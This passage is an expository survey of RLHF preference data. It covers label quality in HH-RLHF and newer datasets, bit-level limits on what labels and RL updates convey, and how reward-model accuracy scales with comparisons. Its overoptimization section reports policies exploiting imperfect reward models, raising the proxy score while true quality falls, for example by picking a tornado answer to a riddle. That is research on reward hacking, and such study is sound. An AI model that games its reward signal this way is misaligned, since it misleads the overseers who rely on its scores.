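In the most detailed check of human labels, Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 answers that crowdworkers had marked as less harmful in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

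A crowdworker who chose the milder of two harmful answers labeled the pair correctly, so these figures are not error rates. The labels cause problems when a developer treats the chosen answer as a good one. A common recipe for DPO does this by fine-tuning the model to imitate the chosen answers before training it on the comparisons. In this dataset, nearly nine in ten of the chosen harmlessness answers would be poor examples to imitate.

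The prompts were also uneven. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, and some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The dataset weights both kinds equally. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, while "American" and "young" showed the opposite pattern. A model could therefore learn to associate some groups with requests it should refuse.

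*Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of HH-RLHF that shows a similar pattern in the harmlessness data. The cleaning removed 903 of 2,307 harmlessness test pairs (39%) as toxic. It removed only about 5% of the 76,256 training pairs in the paper's count, mostly "vague" pairs whose two answers were so close in quality that even people would struggle to choose between them.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues automated the check for the newer datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). They used a separate reward model to score the answers in TuluDPO, the ORPO mixture, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs. In the first four, it gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The rate was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where the difference between the answers is usually a bug. They also found pairs in UltraFeedback where GPT-4 had given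 both answers the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that 20% to 30% of the pairs in popular datasets are in the wrong order, but the evidence doesn't support a figure that exact. When Liu and colleagues tested the same reward model on human votes from Chatbot Arena, it agreed with the votes only 63% of the time. Its developers had also trained it on public preference data, so it may share some of the datasets' biases and miss the resulting errors. For HelpSteer2, Djuhera and colleagues built the pairs from average ratings instead of using Nvidia's direct comparisons, which may have added near-ties. Wang and colleagues found that annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness ratings.

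The disagreements seem to contain useful information. Djuhera and colleagues used them, along with ratings of prompt quality and a better balance of tasks, to select 190,000 pairs from the five datasets. They also removed duplicates, because TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. The selection was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which had supplied some of UltraFeedback's prompts, but the average gain on the other 13 was still 1.7 points. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding, so the higher scores show that the selected pairs were more useful for training, but not that their labels were closer to what people prefer.

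Quality can also matter more than the number of pairs when people supply the labels. Wang and colleagues report earlier results on a set of difficult comparisons where guessing would score about 50%. Reward models with 70 billion parameters scored no higher than 60% after training on HH-RLHF, which has 160,000 comparisons, or on OpenAssistant or the first HelpSteer. They scored more than 80% after training on HelpSteer2's ratings, which cover only about 10,000 prompts. Label noise is one likely reason for the gap, though HelpSteer2's answers may also have been more like those in the test.

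## How much information the labels could carry

Pairs, rankings and demonstrations are different units, but the information in all of them can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. By this measure the preference data was tiny. All the labels for any one of the three assistants would fit in a file smaller than a typical phone photo, while the largest models' weights took up 100 to 350 gigabytes. This difference in size does not mean that the labels determined little of what the assistants did.

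### The most the labels could hold

A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, and it carries the full bit only if nobody could have predicted it better than chance. If a good guesser would have been right 90% of the time, the label adds 0.47 bits on average. A ranking of K answers has K! possible outcomes (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to K), so it carries at most log₂(K!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 bits for nine. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and counting each as 1 bit would give nearly double the true maximum.

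For InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings, the two extremes are

$$33{,}207 \times \log_2(4!) \approx 152{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 19 \text{ kilobytes}$$

$$33{,}207 \times \log_2(9!) \approx 613{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 77 \text{ kilobytes}$$

with 8 bits to a byte and 1,000 bytes to a kilobyte. Labelers could also declare ties, which raises the number of outcomes to 75 for four answers and about 7.1 million for nine. The range would then be 26 to 94 kilobytes, but OpenAI dropped tied pairs, so its training made little use of the extra information.

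At one bit per choice between two responses, the labels in Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons hold at most 20 kilobytes, and those in Llama 2's 1,418,091 hold at most 177 kilobytes. Llama 2's annotators also gave each choice one of four strength ratings. Including the ratings makes eight possible outcomes per comparison, or 3 bits, which raises the maximum to 532 kilobytes. The true figure is lower because annotators did not use the eight outcomes equally often.

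These totals cover only the labels used in training. InstructGPT's labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered up to 11 yes-or-no questions about it. These unused labels could carry as much as 13.8 bits per answer, or 55 bits for a set of four answers, compared with 4.6 bits for the ranking of the set.

Ouyang and colleagues stored their models' weights at 16 bits each, so the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, took up 350 gigabytes. That is at least 4.5 million times the size of its ranking data. At the same precision, Anthropic's largest model would take up 104 gigabytes and the largest Llama 2 model would take up 140.

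### Correcting for disagreement

People make mistakes, and a label that might be wrong carries less than a full bit. A simple model gives an idea of how much less. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each labeler independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

$$\text{bits per label} = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

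H(e), the binary entropy, measures the remaining uncertainty about whether the label is right. OpenAI's agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each labeler was wrong 16% of the time, which leaves 0.36 bits of information per label. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies an error rate of 25%, which leaves 0.20 bits.

| System | Maximum in the labels | After the noise correction | Weights at 16 bits |
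|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 to 77 kilobytes | About 7 to 27 kilobytes | 350 gigabytes |
| Anthropic's assistant | 20 kilobytes | About 4 kilobytes | 104 gigabytes |
| Llama 2-Chat | 177 kilobytes, or 532 with strength ratings | About 35 to 63 kilobytes, without ratings | 140 gigabytes |

The corrected figures for InstructGPT and Llama 2 are especially rough. Multiplying InstructGPT's maximum by 0.36 is only an approximation because the errors within a ranking are related. Meta published no agreement rate for Llama 2's training labels, so the range in the table uses the other two developers' rates.

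The Anthropic figure also depends on assuming that researchers and crowdworkers made mistakes equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time. Each label would then carry only 0.05 bits, and the whole dataset about one kilobyte.

Errors are also spread unevenly over the pairs, because some pairs are easy and others are nearly tied. In the extreme case, everyone would agree on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. That would also produce 72.6% agreement, but the average label would carry 0.45 bits instead of the 0.36 bits in the simple model.

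These two accounts of the noise lead to opposite conclusions about InstructGPT's reward model, which predicted labelers' choices 72.4% of the time. If errors were evenly spread, a perfect judge would have matched 84% of the labels, and the reward model missed much of what they contained. If the errors all came from pairs where labelers chose at random, no judge could have matched more than 72.6%, and the reward model had learned almost everything the labels contained.

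A more basic weakness of the model is its assumption that each pair has one right answer. When a labeler who likes short answers disagrees with one who likes detail, neither has made a mistake. Each label is accurate about the person who gave it and could carry a full bit.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the labelers left out, compared with 72.4% for those whose data the models had learned from. The small gap suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the labelers. The experiment does not show whether the remaining disagreement came from carelessness or taste, because the models received a prompt and an answer but not the labeler's identity, so differences in taste had the same effect as noise. Labelers can also make the same mistake,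 such as trusting a confident falsehood, and then their agreement overstates how much information the labels carry about which answer is better.

### Demonstrations and prompts held more

Each token in a demonstration supplies −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. A token with a 50% chance supplies 1 bit, and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance supplies about 10. If GPT-3 gave the name "Margaret" a 1-in-1,000 chance in the labeler's sentence about serendipity, that name would carry more information than two rankings of four answers each.

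InstructGPT's training demonstrations contained about 555,000 tokens, based on the average lengths for labelers' and customers' prompts. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, gives about 1 bit per token as typical for language-model datasets. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. At these rates, the demonstrations held 69 to 208 kilobytes, probably more than the rankings. The demonstrations needed 0.4 bits per token to exceed the upper noise-corrected estimate for the rankings, and 1.1 to exceed the maximum without the correction.

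The estimate may be too high because OpenAI built several training items from some of the labelers' instructions, so the text overlaps. Many demonstrations were also short and predictable, such as "Positive" or "Negative" for the sentiment of a tweet. But the overlap would have to be very large to bring the estimate below the one for the noise-corrected rankings.

The same is probably true of Llama 2, even though it had 51 comparisons for every demonstration. Without strength ratings, its 1.4 million comparisons could carry at most one bit each, so the demonstrations needed to average only about 51 bits each to match that total. If the demonstrations were as long as the average response in the comparisons, about 235 tokens, they would have held about 800 kilobytes in total at 1 bit per token. Anthropic's assistant had no labeler-written demonstrations.

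People's prompts held even more information. Those in InstructGPT's ranking data averaged 199 tokens and totaled 6.6 million, which is more than 800 kilobytes at 1 bit per token. But neither the reward model nor the policy was trained to predict the prompts, so they probably absorbed little of the wording.

A similar discount applies to demonstrations. Very little of the information in the serendipity sentence concerns how an assistant should respond to instructions. Most of it concerns Margaret, Tom and the exact wording, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict all of it. The demonstrations could therefore contain several times as much information as the rankings and still have less influence on how the assistant behaves.

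### Room in the weights

File size overstates how much a network can remember, because each 16-bit parameter stores fewer than 16 bits of usable information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the usable amount by training small language models on random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. The researchers knew exactly how much information each dataset contained, and they calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions would save in compressing it. That saving, which equals the amount memorized, rose as the datasets grew, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

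Other methods give somewhat lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of trainable parameters that developers add to a finished model without changing its original weights. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, an adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. Its capacity may be higher, because training was short and the measure ignored sequences the adapter had only partly learned.

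At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 170,000 parameters, or one in a million of the model's total, could store all of InstructGPT's rankings, even if each had covered nine answers. The smallest network that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured had 80,400 parameters and stored 339,000 bits at the higher precision, twice the maximum for Anthropic's dataset. They measured models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact number of bits per parameter in a model with 175 billion is uncertain. InstructGPT's rankings would still fit unless the 3.6-bit figure were too high by a factor of about a million.

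The labels also carried far too little information to specify what the assistant should write. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so specifying an arbitrary 100-token answer takes about 1,560 bits, and the rankings could have specified fewer than 400 such answers. With GPT-3 already predicting text at 1 bit per token, an answer of that length would take about 100 bits. The rankings could then have specified about 6,000 answers, still far fewer than the 31,144 prompts used to train the policy. The rest of the assistant's behavior had to come from generalization, with pretraining and the demonstrations supplying most of the content.

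But even the lower estimate of 152,000 bits is enough to distinguish 2^152,000 possibilities, a number with more than 45,000 digits. That is a tiny fraction of what the weights can represent, but still an enormous number of alternatives to choose from.

Training can also change billions of weights without adding billions of bits. Anyone with the starting model, the training code, the data and the random choices made during training could reproduce the changes exactly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about work that compressed fine-tuning changes to about 1 bit per parameter. The paper's smallest model has 3 billion parameters and its largest fine-tuning dataset holds about 30 million bits, so storing the data and repeating the training takes about a hundredth of the space that the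 compressed changes would.

### At most a few bits per answer

Reinforcement learning has its own information limit, which Schulman derives for policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In the basic version, the algorithm finds the weight change that would make the policy's answer more probable, then multiplies it by the advantage, a single number that measures how much better the score was than expected.

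The change in the weights can be written as G = S · A, where S is the direction and A is the advantage. Given the training so far, S depends on the model and the answer but not on the unknown reward function R. Everything an update reveals about R therefore comes through A:

$$I(G; R) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

The mutual information, I(G; R), is how much the update reduces uncertainty about the reward function. H(A) is the uncertainty about the advantage before the answer receives its score, and B is the number of advantage values distinguishable in training. If B is 2, for example when an answer either passes or fails, the limit is 1 bit, however many parameters the model has.

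InstructGPT's reinforcement learning produced 256,000 scored answers. At 1 bit each, the scores would have conveyed 32 kilobytes. If each score had 16 distinguishable values, or 4 bits, the total would have been 128 kilobytes. OpenAI's version of PPO could convey more than this because it also had a value function, a second network that estimates the expected score as the answer unfolds. That network began as a copy of the reward model, so it could provide different information at different tokens. Schulman cautions that the 1-bit estimate may apply only narrowly to policy-gradient methods.

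The rankings, however, set a stricter limit on the labelers' influence. The policy learned from the rankings only through the reward model, and each stage of training can lose information about the labelers' judgments but cannot add any. No matter how long the policy trained, it could not get more information from the rankings than the 77 kilobytes they could hold.

Ord compares this limit with pretraining, where each token supplies about 3 bits. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets any feedback on whether its answer was right. He estimates that on long tasks, the information available for the same amount of computation could be about a million times lower than in pretraining. The gap was smaller for the first assistants, because InstructGPT's answers could not exceed 1,000 tokens. At 1 bit per answer, the ratio was at most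 about 3,000 to one. Ord also cautions that these ratios don't measure how much a model learns, and that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is less useful than knowing whether a task succeeded.

The limit depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If an answer has a 50% chance of passing, the result carries 1 bit, but at 1% it carries only 0.08 bits on average. If the policy never earns any reward, every score is the same, and the policy learns nothing.

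### Learning with thirteen parameters

If reinforcement learning conveys so few bits, a small adapter should be able to store everything the model learns. Thinking Machines tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. Those attempts could provide at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest standard adapter, which has about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. This result fits the argument but doesn't test it strictly, because the adapter had nearly ten parameters for every available bit.

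Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method finds the main directions in each of the model's weight matrices, combines them through fixed random matrices, and trains only a few numbers, which all the layers can share. They used it to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training involved about 90,000 scored attempts, but the 13 parameters could store only 208 bits of information from them.

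Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that an example solution is not labeled to show which parts matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to correct answers are rewarded repeatedly, while the effects of irrelevant variation cancel out over many attempts.

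This supports the idea that bits from different sources differ in value, but the headline result may overstate the effect. In another of the paper's evaluations, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters on harder problems. There was more room for improvement on a wider set of six tests, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of that gain.

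The starting model, which was already an instruction-following assistant rather than a base model, also mattered a great deal. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already present and that training mainly changed the style, for instance by making answers longer. They tested only mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human preferences are noisier, so it may take more labels to convey the same amount of useful information.

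Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested base models, so their results are more relevant to the first assistants. They looked for the shortest program that could raise a model to a given score, not counting the model itself or standard software. The program could contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, all compressed. For one base model with 32 billion parameters, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised accuracy on GSM8K to 72.2%. None of the base models they tested had scored above 29.6% without such a program. A very short program can therefore bring out an ability that pretraining had already provided.

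Following instructions took many more bits. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, the best scores required slightly over 10 million bits, about 1.25 megabytes. At 100,000 bits, which is within the noise-corrected range for InstructGPT's rankings, performance was still far below its maximum. This weakens but does not refute the claim that a few bits are enough to turn any base model into a good assistant. Shorter programs may exist that the researchers did not find, and a model can improve a great deal without reaching its best score.

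Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference for models that had already been post-trained, because post-training had put into the weights what a long program would otherwise have to supply. Some of that change may have come from practice on the tests' own training data, which both models' post-training had included.

### Selecting a behavior or building it

A small amount of information can have a large effect on a model's behavior when it selects among behaviors the model can already produce. Suppose a base model can play 1,024 characters, including a patient teacher, a sarcastic forum user and a polite customer-service agent, and is equally likely to play any of them. Selecting one takes ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining characters. At 0.36 bits per label, that would take at least 28 labels.

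The chosen character would then affect the tone, length and content of every answer. Describing the customer-service agent from scratch might take a million bits, nearly all of which pretraining supplied. The feedback supplied only ten, but a different ten would have produced the sarcastic forum user. Pretraining made the assistant capable of both politeness and sarcasm, and the feedback selected politeness. The number of bits alone does not determine how much the feedback affected behavior, because ten bits could also have selected among nearly identical characters.

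OpenAI made a choice of this kind when it wrote its instructions to labelers. Choosing which of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness should come first takes at most 1.6 bits. But that choice could have changed how labelers ranked every set of answers in which those aims conflicted, and those rankings could in turn have changed how the assistant responded to new prompts.

Training also changed how InstructGPT handled tasks that its labels barely covered. Ouyang and colleagues found that it could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could already do these tasks but needed more careful prompting. Learning them from scratch would have taken far more examples, so the training probably strengthened a general tendency to follow instructions, which then applied to abilities the model already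 had. Quality also improved so much that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results show the combined effect of a small amount of human data, both demonstrations and rankings, but not how much each contributed.

Because InstructGPT's β was so small, even a slight preference could produce a 10-bit change, which multiplies the probability of one answer relative to another by 1,024. In the ideal solution, a score advantage of 0.14 produces this change, and labelers would prefer an answer with that advantage only 53.5% of the time.

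This amplification makes the quality of the bits important. If labelers slightly favor longer answers and the reward model exaggerates that preference, training can amplify the error too. An exact check on a mathematics answer contains little such error. A human comparison may reflect a careless choice, a shared bias or a near-tie, so not all of its bits are about what people want. Preference data can therefore change behavior a great deal, including in ways nobody intended, even though it has fewer bits than pretraining data.

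Selection works less well when the starting model almost never shows the desired behavior. Singling out a behavior that appears in one in a billion answers takes only about 30 bits, far fewer than any of the datasets held. But a model that generates 256,000 answers during training would almost certainly never produce that behavior, so training couldn't reinforce it directly. Training could still reach it in stages if intermediate behaviors were more common and earned higher scores. Otherwise, the developer has to make the behavior more likely first, for example by having a labeler write a demonstration of it.

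## What more comparisons buy: theory and experiments that vary the number

Llama 2 had almost nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic's assistant, but the totals don't show how much the extra comparisons helped. Measuring that requires training the same model on different amounts of data with everything else fixed. Human labels are expensive, so some of the most detailed experiments use a large reward model in place of people. Broadly, the first few thousand comparisons help a lot, and each later doubling adds only a little. The gain depends on which answers the new comparisons cover and how carefully someone judged them.

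### A ceiling on the gain

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on how much M comparisons can improve a model. They imagine a large pool of possible answers, each with an unobserved true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the suitable answers to different prompts overlap. Annotators compare M pairs chosen without knowledge of the scores.

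The starting policy also knows nothing about the scores, so its answers are worth μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, and its gain Δ is the average amount by which its answers beat μ. It may move away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The limit is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

with natural logarithms, so K is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the ceiling, and the proof handles them separately.

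The limit from K exists because very good answers are rare under the starting policy. The share of answers scoring at least z standard deviations above average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), and a policy that gives only those answers has to move by about z²/2 nats. A budget of K therefore lets z reach about √(2K). The formal version uses a standard inequality which implies that, for any positive number t,

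$$t\,\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the limit as tight as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting the answers that were compared, of which there are at most 2M. Because the scores are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best labeled answer that suits the prompt, and on average at most 2pM of them do. The highest of N independent normal scores is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the second limit. The added 1 inside the logarithm allows for choosing an answer with no expected gain when no suitable labeled answer scores above the mean. This limit doesn't depend on how many bits each label carries, so it would be the same if annotators wrote down every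 answer's exact score.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get within a constant factor of the ceiling. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the whole set. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked suitable answer that its KL budget allows. The growth rate is the same with noisy labels, because each answer appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

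Suppose that every answer suits every prompt (p = 1) and that the KL budget is ample. The ceilings for the sizes of Anthropic's and Meta's datasets are then

$$M = 162{,}000:\quad \sigma\sqrt{2\log 324{,}001} \approx 5.04\,\sigma$$

$$M = 1{,}418{,}091:\quad \sigma\sqrt{2\log 2{,}836{,}183} \approx 5.45\,\sigma$$

Using nearly nine times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by 8%. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 15 million comparisons. With only twelve comparisons, the ceiling is already above 2.5σ, half its value for Anthropic's dataset.

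These figures are upper limits, and the method in the proof falls well short of them. With 162,000 comparisons, it can fully rank 569 answers, the best of which averages about 3.1σ. With Meta's total, it can rank 1,684, and the best averages about 3.4σ. Using earlier results to choose each pair would be more efficient. With error-free labels, a knockout tournament would find the best of 162,001 answers in 162,000 comparisons, and that answer would average about 4.5σ. The theory excludes such methods by assuming that nobody uses information about the scores to choose the pairs.

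### Testing the formula with an AI judge

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. A small Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the 70-billion-parameter model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each trained model picked the best of N new answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. The researchers recorded the highest average true score each model reached at any N.

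A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these results. When the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the curve still explained 95% to 96%. Picking the best of N and reweighting the answers by the exponential of their scores, as in the ideal solution for RLHF, gave nearly the same fit.

For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, the alternatives performed as follows:

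| Assumed growth | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

This is strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but weak evidence for the exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the curves for log M and √(log M) have almost the same shape. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fit the results for the two larger reward models significantly better. With noisy labels, log M fit the results for the smallest model slightly better. Each curve also had two adjustable constants and only ten data points, so the fits tested the curve's shape, not the height of the ceiling.

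The theory assumes that labels give no information about unlabeled answers, but real reward models generalize. In the experiment, every test prompt was new, and the Qwen model wrote new answers to each. Applied to this setup, the proof would predict almost no gain. The gain came from the reward models learning which features the judge favored and recognizing them in new text. For example, a reward model might learn from a few comparisons that the judge prefers code that runs, and that preference would apply to every later coding prompt. The proof does not limit this kind of generalization.

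The good fit is therefore a finding about generalization, which the proof does not explain. Returns from generalizing diminished about as quickly as returns from picking the best labeled answer, possibly because a reward model learns broad, common preferences first and rarer cases from later comparisons. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts, but they did not estimate it. So 5.04σ is not a ceiling on what Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons could achieve. The limit from K is more general because it doesn't depend on how the policy learned. It assumes only that extreme scores are no more common under the starting policy than a normal distribution allows.

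The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so its smallest dataset covered two prompts. InstructGPT's comparisons covered 33,207 prompts, with at least six pairs for each. A dataset with more varied prompts might be more informative at the same M, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that variety from the effect of more comparisons.

### More data and overoptimization

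Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used the same design four years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in conditions much closer to InstructGPT's. Their judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the judge's choices and optimized GPT-3-style policies against these smaller models.

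With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that other findings inside OpenAI contradicted this result.

Extra passes over the same comparisons did not make up for a lack of new ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684, with no gain in the policy's true score. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

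The main subject of the paper was overoptimization. As a policy trained against an imperfect reward model, its true score rose, peaked and then fell, even though the reward model kept scoring it higher. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a moderately better reward model can support far more optimization. If a/b is 3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and if a/b is 3.5, it comes at about 148.

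More comparisons raised the true score and reduced its later decline. However, a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the reward model's size, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues set out to fill that gap.

One prompt in the experiments was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten candidate answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the judge also scored well. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the judge's fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and from 30,000 candidates the reward model picked an answer about potholes that the judge scored higher than the sponge. The judge's score rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

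The same experiments give reason not to take the newer theory's KL budget too literally. For 162,000 comparisons and p = 1, the recommended budget is about 12.7 nats, since using more can't raise the ceiling. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than picking the best of N, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. They advise against comparing the two methods by KL.

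Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fit DPO and similar methods. The study had no known true score, so it used GPT-4's judgments of which answers were better.

A 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one when optimized against the reward model, because its answers started out better, but it overoptimized about as much. A stronger starting model may therefore gain less from the same comparisons and be just as prone to overoptimization.

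### Learning curves from human labels

Experiments with real labels show similarly slow growth. For reward models that learned only from helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They did not give the base of the logarithm. Doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point if the logarithm is natural and 0.5 if it is base 10. Doubling the reward model's size adds about half as much. Other data behaved less predictably. On OpenAI's summarization comparisons, the curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

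Before training these reward models on the crowdworkers' choices, Anthropic trained them on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The curves therefore show what the crowdworkers' choices added to that earlier training.

Meta retrained its reward models on the growing dataset as each weekly batch arrived. Accuracy was still rising when the total reached 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta took as a sign that more labels would help. This is consistent with logarithmic growth, which slows but never levels off. Still, the final helpfulness model matched annotators' choices on only 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs, many of which were close to ties.

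New comparisons also become harder to learn from as assistants improve. Anthropic's final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons from the earliest models, 70% from the rejection-sampling stage and 67% from models already trained with RLHF.

Bai and colleagues split their data in half to find out how much a policy depends on the particular comparisons it learns from. They trained a separate reward model on each half, which had about 70,000 comparisons. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores were close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 answers. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did.

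Either half was therefore enough to steer the early part of training in the same direction, but some of the later apparent gains were specific to one set of labels. The experiment varied the size of the reward models, and larger ones held up better. More data would probably have delayed the point where this happened, but the experiment did not vary the size of the halves. The test can also miss errors that both reward models share, because both halves came from the same crowdworkers and the same kinds of model. When crowdworkers compared versions of Anthropic's final assistant, the improvement was smaller than its reward model had predicted. Much of the difference arose because the conversations in that test were unlike the prompts used in training.

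OpenAI also tested how much its results depended on who supplied the labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model predicted the preferences of labelers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for labelers included in it. Measured from the 50% expected by guessing, 88% of the accuracy carried over to new people. A separate group of labelers who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. More labels from the same 40 people would thus have mostly improved the model's estimate of preferences that those people shared. OpenAI recruited both groups through the same two vendors, so these results don't show that a wider public would agree.

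### Better comparisons or more of them

The gain from doubling the data varies between datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. Doubling the data helped most with SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, where it raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 2.4% to 4.7%, compared with the 1.1% per doubling that OpenAI's summarization team had estimated. The larger models gained less than the smaller ones, presumably because they had less left to learn.

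Results were worse on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. More data often brought no improvement and sometimes reduced the score. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF was best on reasoning and UltraFeedback was best on chat, so how well the data matched the test mattered more than the amount of data.

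Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the labels at random. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, which they describe as robust. But at the low end of that range, a model that was originally right 70% of the time would drop to 55%, only 5 points above guessing.

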